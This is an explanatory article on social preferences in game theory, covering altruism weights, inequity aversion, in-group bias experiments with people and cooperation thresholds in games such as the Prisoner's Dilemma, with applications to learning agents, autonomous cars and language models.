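# Social preferences and group identity in artificial agents: how caring about others changes cooperation and conflict

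## Payoffs, utilities and the ways an agent can care about others

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of some quantity, such as points in a game, minutes saved on a journey or money earned. In most designs that quantity concerns the agent alone. An agent with a social preference pursues a quantity that also depends on what happens to another agent, a group or a cause. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people, who often give money to strangers, refuse unfair bargains and favour members of their own group. Computer scientists have since built social preferences into simulated agents and driving software, and they look for similar tendencies in language models, the systems behind chatbots. Saying that an agent "cares" about others does not imply that it feels anything. Concern for others can bring about cooperation, leave behaviour unchanged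 or make everyone worse off, and much depends on whether it extends to all the agents involved or only some of them.

### A game and its equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In the game below, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

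| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Row player defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs of 6, 10 and 1 come from an example in *AI and the Sense of Self* (Srinivasa and Deshmukh, 2022). A lone cooperator gets 0.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the most, taking the other's choice as fixed. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 6 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the best response either way. The same holds for the column player, so both defect and each gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet each would get 6 if both cooperated. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interest are called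 social dilemmas, and this one, the Prisoner's Dilemma, is the best known. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) calls the sum of all payoffs the social welfare and the combination of choices with the largest sum the social optimum. Here the sum is 12 under mutual cooperation, 10 when one player exploits the other, and 2 under mutual defection.

### Payoff and utility

The numbers in the table are material payoffs, which are what each agent itself receives. Utility is the quantity an agent acts to maximise. For a selfish agent the two are the same, and early experimenters often assumed that this was true of people too. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that claims to have seen people violate Nash equilibrium in the laboratory are usually premature. People may well depart from it in many situations, but few experiments show that they do, because experimenters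 specify the money at stake and seldom try to find out what their subjects want. Someone who turns down an insulting offer may be playing an equilibrium of the game defined by their own utilities. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use two terms from social psychology for this distinction: the "given matrix" of payoffs and the "effective matrix" that results once a player has weighed them. To model any form of caring, one rewrites each cell according to the agent's concerns and then looks for best responses in the new table.

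The original payoffs are a better measure than utilities of how successful an outcome is. When an agent that counts the other's payoff as fully as its own meets a selfish one, the first cooperates and the second defects. The cooperator receives nothing, but its utility is 0 + 10 = 10, not far below the 12 it would have had from mutual cooperation, even though it is being exploited. Adding the two agents' utilities is more misleading still, because the selfish agent's gain is counted twice. The pair scores 10 + 10 = 20 here and only 12 + 6 = 18 under mutual cooperation, although its material total is 2 lower here.

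Apt and Schäfer show that this double counting is harmless when every player has the same concern for the total, because each sum grows by the same factor and the ranking of outcomes does not change. It is misleading when some agents care about the total and others do not, so work on altruistic players in games tends to keep the two measures separate. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games* (2013), for example, has each player minimise a "perceived cost" that includes the costs of others, but still measures the quality of the result by the costs in the original game.

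### One preference in several notations

The simplest form of caring adds a fraction of the other's payoff to one's own:

utility = own + w × other

The altruism weight w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for an agent that counts both payoffs equally. With w = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, and exploiting a cooperator is worth 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. So this agent still defects against a cooperator, even though it gives the other agent's payoff half the weight of its own. How large w must be to make cooperation the better choice depends on the payoffs.

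A second notation uses weights that sum to one. The agent's utility is a convex combination of the two payoffs, with weight a on the other's payoff and 1 − a on its own, where a = w/(1 + w). A third notation comes from psychology, where social value orientation expresses the balance as an angle. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) defines utility as the cosine of the angle times one's own reward plus the sine times the other's. It labels 0 degrees egoistic, 45 degrees prosocial, 90 degrees altruistic and −45 degrees competitive. Dividing by the cosine gives the first formula, with w equal to the tangent of the angle.

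The three forms express the same preference because they differ only by a positive factor, and multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number does not change which option ranks highest. The table gives the setting that matches w = 0.5 in each notation, and adds two forms common in game theory, which use the total payoff of both players.

| Utility | Value of w | Setting for w = 0.5 | Both cooperate | Exploiting a cooperator |
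|---|---|---|---|---|
| own + w × other | w | 0.5 | 9 | 10 |
| (1 − a) × own + a × other | a/(1 − a) | a = 1/3 | 6 | 6.67 |
| cos(angle) × own + sin(angle) × other | tan(angle) | 26.6 degrees | 8.05 | 8.94 |
| (1 − α) × own + α × total | α | α = 0.5 | 9 | 10 |
| own + α × total | α/(1 + α) | α = 1 | 18 | 20 |

The last two rows often cause confusion because the total already includes the agent's own payoff. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the fourth form. When welfare is the plain sum of payoffs, an altruism level of 0.5 in that form means w = 0.5, while a = 0.5 in the second row means w = 1. Apt and Schäfer use the fifth form and prove conversions between it and three others. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) also treats most variants as equivalent after rescaling. The equivalence breaks down for an agent that cares only about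 the other, which has a = 1 and an angle of 90 degrees but no finite w.

Psychologists usually measure a person's social value orientation with the slider test introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011). The subject makes six choices, each along a line of possible splits between self and another person, and the average amounts given to self and other determine an angle. The six lines cover only part of the plane, so a perfect altruist scores 61.39 degrees and a perfect competitor −16.26, and the tangent of a measured score does not give w. McKee and colleagues use "social value orientation" for a different preference. Their agents lose utility in proportion to the gap between a target angle and the angle of the rewards that the group received. With a target of 45 degrees, the penalty is zero under both mutual cooperation and mutual defection,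 since both split the rewards evenly. This preference is closer to a taste for equality than to a weight on the other's welfare.

A negative w represents spite. With w = −0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 6 − 3 = 3 and exploiting a cooperator is still worth 10, so the temptation to defect grows from 4 to 7. A spiteful agent will also accept a lower payoff to harm another. The first notation still works for negative w, but the conversion to a is undefined at w = −1, where 1 + w is zero.

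### Weights that depend on the situation

A single weight treats the other's payoff in the same way whether the other is rich or poor. In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players it reads:

utility = own − α × (the amount by which one is behind) − β × (the amount by which one is ahead)

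This α is unrelated to the one above. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. A person with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. A person with α = 4 who is behind will give up one dollar to reduce the other's payoff by 1.25 dollars.

In the running game, an inequity-averse agent with α = 1 and β = 0.5 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 to it, less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Being exploited is worth 0 − 1 × 10 = −10, far less than the 1 from mutual defection. The altruist with w = 0.5 also cares about the other's payoff, but it does the reverse. It defects against a cooperator because that is worth 10 rather than 9, and it cooperates with a defector because that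 is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 rather than 1.5. They differ because the inequity-averse agent's concern for the other depends on who is ahead. Rearranging its formula shows that when it is ahead, it puts weight β on the other's payoff and 1 − β on its own, which is altruism. When it is behind, the weight on the other's payoff is −α, which is spite.

The weight can also depend on who the other agent is. An agent's in-group is everyone it counts as belonging with itself, and its out-group is everyone else. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, used the second notation to estimate separate weights for the two, mostly from students whom they had sorted into groups by taste in paintings. Subjects who were ahead put an average weight of 0.474 on an in-group partner's payoff and 0.323 on an out-group partner's. Subjects who were behind put −0.112 on an out-group partner's payoff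 and a weight not distinguishable from zero on an in-group partner's. In the running game, exploiting an in-group cooperator would then be worth 0.526 × 10 = 5.26, less than the 6 from cooperating, while exploiting an out-group cooperator would be worth 0.677 × 10 = 6.77. An agent with these weights would therefore cooperate with the first and exploit the second, even if both had behaved identically. This shows that a moderate difference in weights can reverse a choice, but it doesn't predict how people would play this game, because the estimates are averages from other games in which individual choices varied a good deal.

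Srinivasa and Deshmukh replace the two categories with a sliding scale. Their agent identifies with a set of things, which may include other agents, groups or abstract causes, each at some distance d from itself. The agent weights each one's payoff by γ^d, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a partner at distance 1 has w = 0.5 and mutual cooperation is worth 9, as before. At distance 2, the weight falls to 0.25 and the value of mutual cooperation to 7.5, while exploiting the partner is still worth 10. (The published formula also divides by the sum of the weights, which doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the distances stay fixed.) *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024) applies the same model to bargaining and keeps the distinction between external payoffs and the agent's internal valuation of them. Because these weights are never negative,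 the model can represent indifference to outsiders but not hostility.

With more than two agents, w can multiply either the sum of the others' payoffs or their average. If four others receive 6 each, w = 0.5 adds 12 to an agent's utility under the sum and 3 under the average. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses the average, so an agent among n players maximises the group's total payoff only when w = n − 1, rather than when w = 1 as under the sum.

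### Cooperation without caring

Agents can cooperate without caring about one another's welfare. In some games their interests don't conflict, and Schwarting and colleagues note that two egoistic drivers may cooperate when both benefit. In a social dilemma, a penalty can make cooperation the selfish choice. For example, a fine of 5 for defecting lowers the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 10 to 5, so a selfish agent prefers the 6 it gets from mutual cooperation.

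Repeating the game can also lead a selfish agent to cooperate. Suppose that after every round the two agents meet again with probability p, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. A selfish agent that always cooperates can expect a total payoff of 6/(1 − p). If it defects from the start, it gets 10 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 10 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating therefore yields at least as much as defecting when p is at least 4/9. The selfish agent considers only its own payoff, so it defects if it learns that the current round is the last, whereas an agent whose w is high enough to make it cooperate in a single round still cooperates.

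One-shot, anonymous experiments are useful because they remove reputation and fear of retaliation as motives. In *Why Social Preferences Matter*, Fehr and Fischbacher use them to isolate reciprocity, which they define as answering kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility even when no material gain can follow. They count reciprocity as a social preference and distinguish it sharply from the strategic give and take of repeated games. They also distinguish it from altruism, which is unconditional and so cannot explain why many people cooperate only if others do.

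Inequity aversion differs from reciprocity, though it often produces the same behavior and is easier to calculate with. The formulas above all assign utility to payoffs and ignore how those payoffs came about. No function of the final payoffs alone can reproduce the results of experiments Weibull cites on splitting a sum of money, in which people's willingness to reject an unequal offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered.

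### Where an artificial agent's utility comes from

Sometimes a designer specifies an agent's utility directly. Srinivasa and Deshmukh's agents compute theirs from a formula. Schwarting and colleagues propose that a user could set an autonomous car's angle, or that the car could adjust it to the traffic.

In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error in response to a numerical reward, researchers add the concern for others to that reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares three such additions: the others' average outcome, a term with an angle, and the Fehr–Schmidt penalties. The angle term already includes the agent's own reward and is then added to it, so that reward counts twice. At 45 degrees and a strength of 1, the effective w is therefore about 0.41 rather than 1, ignoring the paper's smoothing of rewards over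 time. After training, the agent acts on its observations alone and no longer needs to calculate the social term. The term shaped the agent's habits during training, but whether they persist in an unfamiliar situation has to be tested.

The third route infers an agent's utility from its behaviour. Schwarting and colleagues estimate a human driver's angle by finding the value that best explains the car's path so far. Villin and Dimitrakakis try to recover both an agent's altruism and its private rewards, but find that behaviour within a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous even when the altruism is known. Observing each agent in sufficiently different groups removes most of the ambiguity. However, their method assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone, which rules out favouritism.

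A language model's concern for others usually has to be inferred from its choices, because its developers need not have written a weight on anyone's payoff into it. A researcher offers the model choices, fits one of the formulas and reports the number that fits best. The fitted utility function only summarises behaviour, and even that requires some consistency, since no utility function can represent an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If rewording the options changes the model's choices, the number reflects the wording as much as the model. The same choice can also have several explanations. If a model cooperates in the game used as the running example when told that its partner will cooperate, the cause could be a high weight w on the partner's payoff, inequity aversion or an instruction to be fair. Telling the model that its partner will defect helps to separate the first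 two, because an altruist with such a high w would still cooperate, while an inequity-averse agent would defect.

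## Experiments with people on social preferences and group identity

The formulas for agents that care about others come from experiments in which people divided real money with strangers. The experimenters saw only people's choices and had to infer the preferences behind them, as researchers now do with language models.

### Dictator, ultimatum and public goods games

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous partner, who has no say. A selfish dictator passes nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, only about 20% of dictators passed nothing, while 60% gave something but less than half, and 20% gave exactly half. Hardly anyone gives more than half.

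In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a partner a share of a sum, and if the partner rejects the offer, both get nothing. A selfish partner would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. In the studies Fehr and Schmidt compiled, about 60 to 80% of offers were between 40 and 50% of the sum, only about 3% were below 20%, and partners often rejected low offers.

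Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion explains the rejections. A partner who accepts a share s of less than half ends up behind by 1 − 2s, so accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s), where α is the dislike of being behind. Rejecting is worth zero. The partner therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is one third for α = 1 and 44% for α = 4. A proposer's offer is harder to interpret, because someone who offers half may dislike being ahead or may be selfish and fear rejection. Dictators' gifts are better evidence of concern for the other person, because the recipient cannot reject them.

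In a public goods game, each member of a group can keep an endowment or contribute it to a common pot. Fehr and Gächter ran a version with four players in which each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. Fehr and Schmidt compiled results from games of this kind and found that 73% of subjects contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Gächter then let the same players pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. About 80% now contributed everything in the final round. If all the players were selfish, none would pay to punish, so none would have a reason to contribute to avoid punishment.

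Inequity aversion can explain both results. Without punishment, people who are willing to contribute when everyone does will stop when others free-ride, because contributing leaves them with less than the free-riders. With punishment, the same dislike of being behind makes them willing to pay to reduce free-riders' earnings. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a single member with a strong enough dislike of being behind (a high α) and enough dislike of being ahead can make it worthwhile for three selfish members to contribute.

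In some games, disliking inequality does not change the outcome. When nine proposers competed to have one responder accept their offer, the responder ended up with the whole sum within about six rounds in all four countries tested. No proposer could prevent an unequal outcome by offering less, so the model predicts this result however much the players dislike inequality.

To check whether one population could produce all these results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4, and that 40% dislike being ahead strongly enough (β above 0.5) to share equally. They chose these figures to fit the ultimatum game and then applied them to other games. Only 2.6% of randomly chosen groups of four would consist entirely of people with β above 0.5, so cooperation without punishment should be rare. With punishment, 61% of groups could sustain it.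 Fehr and Schmidt call this a crude test, and the figures are not measurements of individuals. The formula fails in the dictator game, where it predicts that everyone gives either nothing or half. They suggest that the dislike of being ahead grows more than proportionally with the gap, which would allow for gifts in between.

### Equality or the total

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) argued that the standard games cannot separate the possible motives. For example, rejecting a low offer reduces inequality but also punishes the person who made it. They ran 29 simpler games with 467 participants, mostly students, in Barcelona and Berkeley. In the three choices below, one person decided for both, and the other had done nothing to reward or punish.

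| Options (chooser's payoff, other's payoff) | Prediction of inequity aversion | Prediction of concern for the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 or 400, 750 | the equal split | the larger total | 31% chose the equal split |
| 400, 400 or 375, 750 | the equal split | the larger total, if the concern is strong enough | 48% in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley chose the larger total |
| 200, 800 or 0, 0 | 0, 0 if α is above 1/3 | 200, 800 | none of 36 people chose 0, 0 |

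In the middle row, which is the clearest test, about half of the choosers chose to give up 25 units and fall further behind someone else, which no inequity-averse person would do. In Berkeley they gave up 25 cents so that a stranger could have another $3.50, and a modest weight of w = 25/350, or about 0.07, is enough to explain that choice. The bottom row conflicts with Fehr and Schmidt's figures, under which 70% of people have an α of at least 0.5 and should have destroyed the money.

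Fehr and Schmidt had already offered a partial answer, arguing that their α can stand for resentment of unfair intentions as well as dislike of inequality itself. They cite an experiment by Blount in which people demanded more when a proposer chose the offer than when a random device did. If α does include resentment, it should be smaller when nobody has behaved badly, and an α estimated from ultimatum games would exaggerate how much people mind simply being poorer than someone else. But the matter isn't settled. Even when the other player had passed up an even split to force the choice in the bottom row, only 9 to 12% destroyed the money. Charness and Rabin concede that such low rates limit how much their result shows about rejections in ultimatum games.

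Charness and Rabin's subjects did care who was ahead. When giving up 100 units would raise the other person's payoff by 400, 73% did so if both would end up with 600, but only 33% did if they would fall behind. Across all the two-player games, people who were ahead put an average weight of about 0.42 on the other's payoff and 0.58 on their own, which corresponds to w = 0.74. People who were behind put a weight close to zero on the other's payoff. The weight on the other's payoff fell by about 0.11 if the other person had behaved selfishly. In Barcelona, the share willing to pay the 25 units dropped from 48% to 7% when the other player had just turned down an equal split of 550 each. A generous move did not raise the share, with 38% paying after one. Charness and Rabin warn that their estimates depend on the games they chose, and they don't claim to have disproved inequity aversion, which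 some of their subjects seemed to have.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether a utility function could describe people's generosity. According to Fehr and Charness's *Online Appendix for Social Preferences*, 176 students each made between 8 and 11 dictator choices in which the price of giving varied, so that giving the other person a dollar might cost more or less than a dollar. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, rules out circular choices, such as picking A over B in one problem and B over A in another where A was cheaper. Andreoni and Miller found that over 98% of subjects made choices consistent with a stable preference. Eckel (2021), in a review also titled *Giving according to GARP*, adds that people adjusted their gifts to price and endowment much as shoppers adjust purchases. Many also gave to people who were already getting more,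 as Charness and Rabin point out, and this again counts against inequity aversion. But consistent choices don't reveal a motive, because someone who gives out of sympathy and someone who gives to look decent can both choose consistently.

### Minimal groups

In all these games the other person was a stranger. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, asked how little it takes to make people favour some strangers over others. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a guide to this line of research, boys of 14 and 15 guessed the number of dots on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, but they had assigned the groups at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each boy then divided money between other anonymous boys, known only by their group,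 and could give none to himself. Researchers have since tried versions of this design on language models.

The boys divided points by picking a column from a matrix of paired payoffs. A matrix might run from 7 points for an in-group member and 1 for an out-group member, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The last column is best for both recipients, and the first gives the in-group its largest lead. Tajfel and colleagues found that the boys favoured their own group and were drawn more strongly to a larger lead than to a larger joint total, even where the lead cost their own group money. In this example, someone who gives the in-group member's payoff a weight of 1 would prefer the first column to the last only if they gave the out-group member's payoff a weight below −0.5, which implies spite rather than indifference.

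Tajfel's boys had nothing of their own at stake. Chen and Li put group labels into 24 games taken or adapted from Charness and Rabin, most of which set the subject's own earnings against someone else's. Their 562 subjects gave up more for members of their own painting group, as the weights quoted earlier indicate. They were also 18.6 percentage points more likely to reward an in-group member's good turn and 12.8 points less likely to punish a bad one. (Chen and Li mention a bargaining experiment with the opposite result, in which people punished unfair offers from their own group more heavily.)

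In these games, group identity did more harm between groups than good within them, compared with a control condition that had no groups. People in the control who were ahead put a weight of 0.427 on the other person's payoff. With groups, that weight was about 0.05 higher for insiders and about 0.10 lower for outsiders. In-group pairs also earned somewhat more than control pairs, but the difference could be chance. Out-group pairs earned less, and that difference was statistically significant when Chen and Li calculated what each person would have earned on average against every possible partner.

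Individuals vary widely around these averages. In Chen and Li's main treatment, only 39% of subjects ever treated insiders and outsiders differently. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, suggest that bias may depend more on such individual tendencies than on the history or nature of the division between groups. The effect also varies with the game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that Chen and Li review, minimal groups had no effect on cooperation, though more salient groups did.

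### Helping one's own group or harming the other

Someone who favours insiders may be indifferent to outsiders or may want them to lose. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives in many games, because every act that helps one group hurts the other. *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) introduces a game that separates them. Each member of two groups receives money and can keep it, put it into a pool that benefits their own group, or put it into a pool that benefits their own group and also takes money from the other group.

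Suppose a token is worth 2 to the person who keeps it, and either pool pays 1 per token to each of three group members. Contributing a token to either pool costs the giver 1 and brings the group 3 in total. The only difference is that the harmful pool also makes the other group lose. Halevy and colleagues found that people contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When group members could talk beforehand, they contributed more to it but did not become more aggressive. In the older version of the game, which has only the harmful pool, an observer could easily have mistaken the same wish to help for hostility.

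This is hard to reconcile with the boys who gave up money for a larger lead, possibly because a matrix invites comparison by showing the two recipients' payoffs side by side, while the two pools let people help their own group without affecting the other. Behavior may also differ between groups with a real rivalry. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Hostility became an important motive when people could express it by withholding help from the other group, especially where enmity was strong, but it mattered less when they had to inflict a loss. A fixed weight on outsiders' payoffs cannot capture this difference, because it treats a loss of 1 and a missed gain of 1 alike.

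### Groups in the middle

Most people outside one's own group still have something in common with it. Houf and Schwieren (2026), in *Going Beyond the In-/Out-Group Dichotomy*, studied such "middle groups" with 376 participants at two German universities. They defined groups by four markers: taste in paintings, university, online session, and a short task completed together. In-group members shared all four markers, middle-group members shared some, and out-group members shared none.

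In Houf and Schwieren's experiment, participants silently chose one of two or three cups, rolled a die in private, and put a coin into the cup that a rule prescribed for that choice and roll. Each cup's contents went to a member of one of the groups. Nobody could check the choice or the roll, so participants could cheat in favour of any group, and the researchers could detect cheating only by comparing the totals with what chance would produce.

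When the middle group shared both university and taste in paintings, the in-group received 17.8% more coins than the rule implied, the middle group 2.9% less and the out-group 14.9% less. When the middle group shared only the university, it received 11.0% less, close to the out-group's 11.4% less. The results were similar when it shared only a taste in paintings. Houf and Schwieren conclude that people need a minimum of overlap before they treat a group differently from outsiders. This would count against models, such as Srinivasa and Deshmukh's, in which concern for others decreases gradually with distance.

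The evidence for such a threshold is only suggestive. A middle group that shared paintings and session but not university lost 7.5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the out-group's loss. The amounts are also small. The 17.8% is less than two extra coins over 30 rounds, with each coin worth 10 euro cents. Because every coin given to one group is one fewer for the others, the out-group's loss need not reflect ill will. An earlier experiment, *The minimal group paradigm*, found no discrimination when there were three minimal groups instead of two, although it described itself as preliminary.

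### Other explanations for the same choices

People might favour insiders because they expect favours in return. Chen and Li discuss a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Yamagishi and Kiyonari in which players cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders when both players moved at once. The difference disappeared when players moved first and their partner could respond directly. Yamagishi and Kiyonari inferred that people favour insiders because they assume group members look after one another, and that group membership stops mattering once people can count on a direct response.

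Chen and Li's subjects had chatted with their group about paintings before the games, which might have led them to expect favours from one another. When Chen and Li repeated the experiment without the chat, behaviour changed significantly in only one of the 24 games, although people who had chatted reported feeling more attached to their group. Chen and Li's estimates of charity and envy also come from players who moved last, so their partners could not repay them. These checks rule out calculated exchange better than they rule out a habit of mutual favour, which a group label alone might trigger. The die-rolling experiment has the same limitation. Participants could not influence what they got from others, but they knew that other members of their group were filling cups too and may have felt that they should do their part, which is closer to following a group norm than to caring about the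 people in the group.

Subjects may also do what they think the experimenter wants. Someone who decides first for an insider and then for an outsider can easily guess the point of the study. Chen and Li ran sessions in which each person met only insiders or only outsiders and found no significant change in behaviour. Houf and Schwieren had participants roll dice in private, so that no single choice could reveal cheating. Participants still favoured insiders, so fear of being observed probably doesn't explain all of the favouritism, but a participant who had guessed the hypothesis could still have cheated to please the experimenter.

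Fehr and Schmidt address the concern about small stakes by citing ultimatum games in Indonesia over 200,000 rupiah, three months' income for the subjects. Offers were still fairly equal, and subjects still rejected low ones. No comparable test supports the estimates of group bias, and Chen and Li's subjects earned about $19 each for the whole session. Whether the money is real can also matter. When Charness and Rabin asked students in Barcelona how they would behave in hypothetical games, some answers suggested a stronger dislike of inequality than choices in games played for money did.

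## Theory of two-player games: when caring brings cooperation

Charness and Rabin's subjects weighted another person's payoff about three quarters as much as their own when they were ahead, and almost not at all when they were behind. Whether concern of that strength leads to cooperation depends on the game. For two-player games, we can work out the answer with simple algebra, and more concern does not always lead to more cooperation.

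### Thresholds for two altruists

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section once, and each puts the same altruism weight w on the other's payoff. Writing own + w × other in each cell gives the row player these utilities:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 6 + 6w | 10w |
| **Row player defects** | 10 | 1 + w |

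If the column player cooperates, the row player does better by cooperating when 6 + 6w > 10, or w > 2/3. If the column player defects, the row player does better by cooperating when 10w > 1 + w, or w > 1/9. As angles of social value orientation, these thresholds are 33.7 and 6.3 degrees. The first is much higher because defecting against a cooperator raises the row player's payoff by 4 and lowers the column player's by 6, whereas defecting against a defector raises the row player's payoff by only 1 and lowers the column player's by 9.

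| Weight w of both agents | Best response to a cooperator | Best response to a defector | Equilibria without randomising | Material total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/9 | defect | defect | both defect | 2 |
| 1/9 to 2/3 | defect | cooperate | one cooperates, the other defects | 10 |
| above 2/3 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate | 12 |

In the middle range the game has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to swerve only if the other does not. Moderate altruism raises the material total from 2 to 10, but the agent that defects gets all of it. The agent that cooperates gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both were selfish. The game does not determine which agent cooperates. If the agents cannot settle that, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each cooperates with probability (9w − 1)/(3 + 3w). With w = 0.5, each cooperates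 seven times in nine and expects a material payoff of 5.4. With w = 0.2, each cooperates only two times in nine and expects 2.6.

Each threshold applies to an agent's own weight, so mutual cooperation requires both agents' weights to be above 2/3. An agent with w = 0.9 that meets one with w = 0.5 gets nothing, because the second agent still prefers to exploit the first despite caring about it.

*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) gives both thresholds for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Each is the agent's own gain from defecting divided by the loss it inflicts. In the running game, the threshold against defectors is lower than the one against cooperators, but other payoffs reverse the order. In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation pays 8 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and the other payoffs are still 10 and 0. Mutual cooperation then becomes an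 equilibrium at w = 1/4, while mutual defection remains one until w = 2/3. Between those values, each agent wants to do whatever the other does. The middle range is Chicken when the two payoffs from matching choices add up to less than the two from mismatched choices, as in the running game (6 + 1 < 10 + 0). It is a matching game when they add up to more, as in this example (8 + 4 > 10 + 0).

Altruism does not help in some matching games. Two altruists who want to meet can get stuck at the worse of two meeting places, because going to the better place alone would hurt them both. Alger and Weibull compare altruists with "moralists", who put weight on what they would receive if the partner acted as they do. Enough weight on this rules out the worse meeting place, as does team reasoning, in which agents ask what they should do as a group. In the dilemma used as the running example, mutual cooperation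 becomes an equilibrium for moralists at a weight of 4/9, compared with 2/3 for altruists.

### Inequity aversion and trust

The inequity-averse agent in the first section cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors. Any inequity-averse agent does this if β, its dislike of being ahead, is above 0.4, because exploiting a cooperator is worth 10 − 10β to it, which is then less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. A game between two such agents has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

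Such an agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability at least (1 + 10α)/(10α + 10β − 3), where α is its dislike of being behind. For α = 1 and β = 0.5, this is 11/12, or about 92%. A stronger dislike of being behind raises the threshold because being exploited is then worse for the agent. Under Fehr and Schmidt's limits on α and β, the threshold is never below about 65%. They assumed that 40% of people have a high enough β. If only those people would ever cooperate here, someone matched with a random stranger could be at most 40% confident that the stranger would cooperate, so everyone would defect. An altruist with w above 2/3 does not need this confidence, but it also cooperates with a partner it knows will defect.

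With the average weights from Charness and Rabin's experiments, the same pattern still holds, but only narrowly, because exploiting a cooperator is worth 5.8 and mutual cooperation is worth 6.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer generalise the upper threshold to what they call the selfishness level of a game. Their agents maximise own payoff + α × total payoff, and the level is the smallest α at which a social optimum is a Nash equilibrium. In a game like the running one, it equals a defector's gain divided by the resulting fall in the total. A lone defector gains 10 − 6 = 4 while the total falls by 12 − 10 = 2, so the level is 2. Since w = α/(1 + α), this corresponds to w = 2/3, the threshold found above. In the four-person public goods game of the previous section, a player who withholds a unit gains 0.6 and lowers the total by 0.6, so the level is 1. This corresponds to w = 1/2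 when w multiplies the sum of the others' payoffs.

Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the selfishness level unchanged. Changing the payoff for mutual defection also leaves it unchanged, as long as mutual cooperation remains the optimum. This insensitivity to the mutual-defection payoff is a weakness. If mutual defection gave each player 5 instead of 1, the level would still be 2, but mutual defection would also be an equilibrium for w between 2/3 and 1. A low selfishness level means that a little concern makes the best outcome stable, but it does not guarantee that the agents will reach it.

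Some games have an infinite selfishness level, and there no w below 1 is enough. Apt and Schäfer's examples include Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of the same product to make. At the output that maximises the firms' joint profit, a slight increase by one firm hardly changes the joint profit, because the total is flat at its peak, but it clearly raises that firm's own profit. The ratio of private gain to joint loss grows without limit as the increase gets smaller. Partial concern still reduces the overproduction, but only full concern removes it. (The total here is the firms' profit alone, so their customers may prefer them selfish.)

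### Two altruists in the same lane

When two players care strongly about each other, both may hold back and neither benefits. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) considers a car that is approaching a stopped vehicle and wants to move into the next lane, where a second car is driving. The first car can change lanes or brake, and the second can continue or give way. If exactly one of them goes ahead, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both go ahead they crash, and if both hold back neither gets what it wants.

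In Geary and Gouk's model, each car picks whichever of the two good outcomes it prefers and plays its part in it. As a result, two selfish cars both go ahead, while two cars that care only about each other both hold back. Both holding back is not a Nash equilibrium, because an altruist would go if it knew the other would give way, since waiting would help nobody. The cars fail because each assumes it gets to choose the outcome. They know each other's weights but lack a rule about who goes first.

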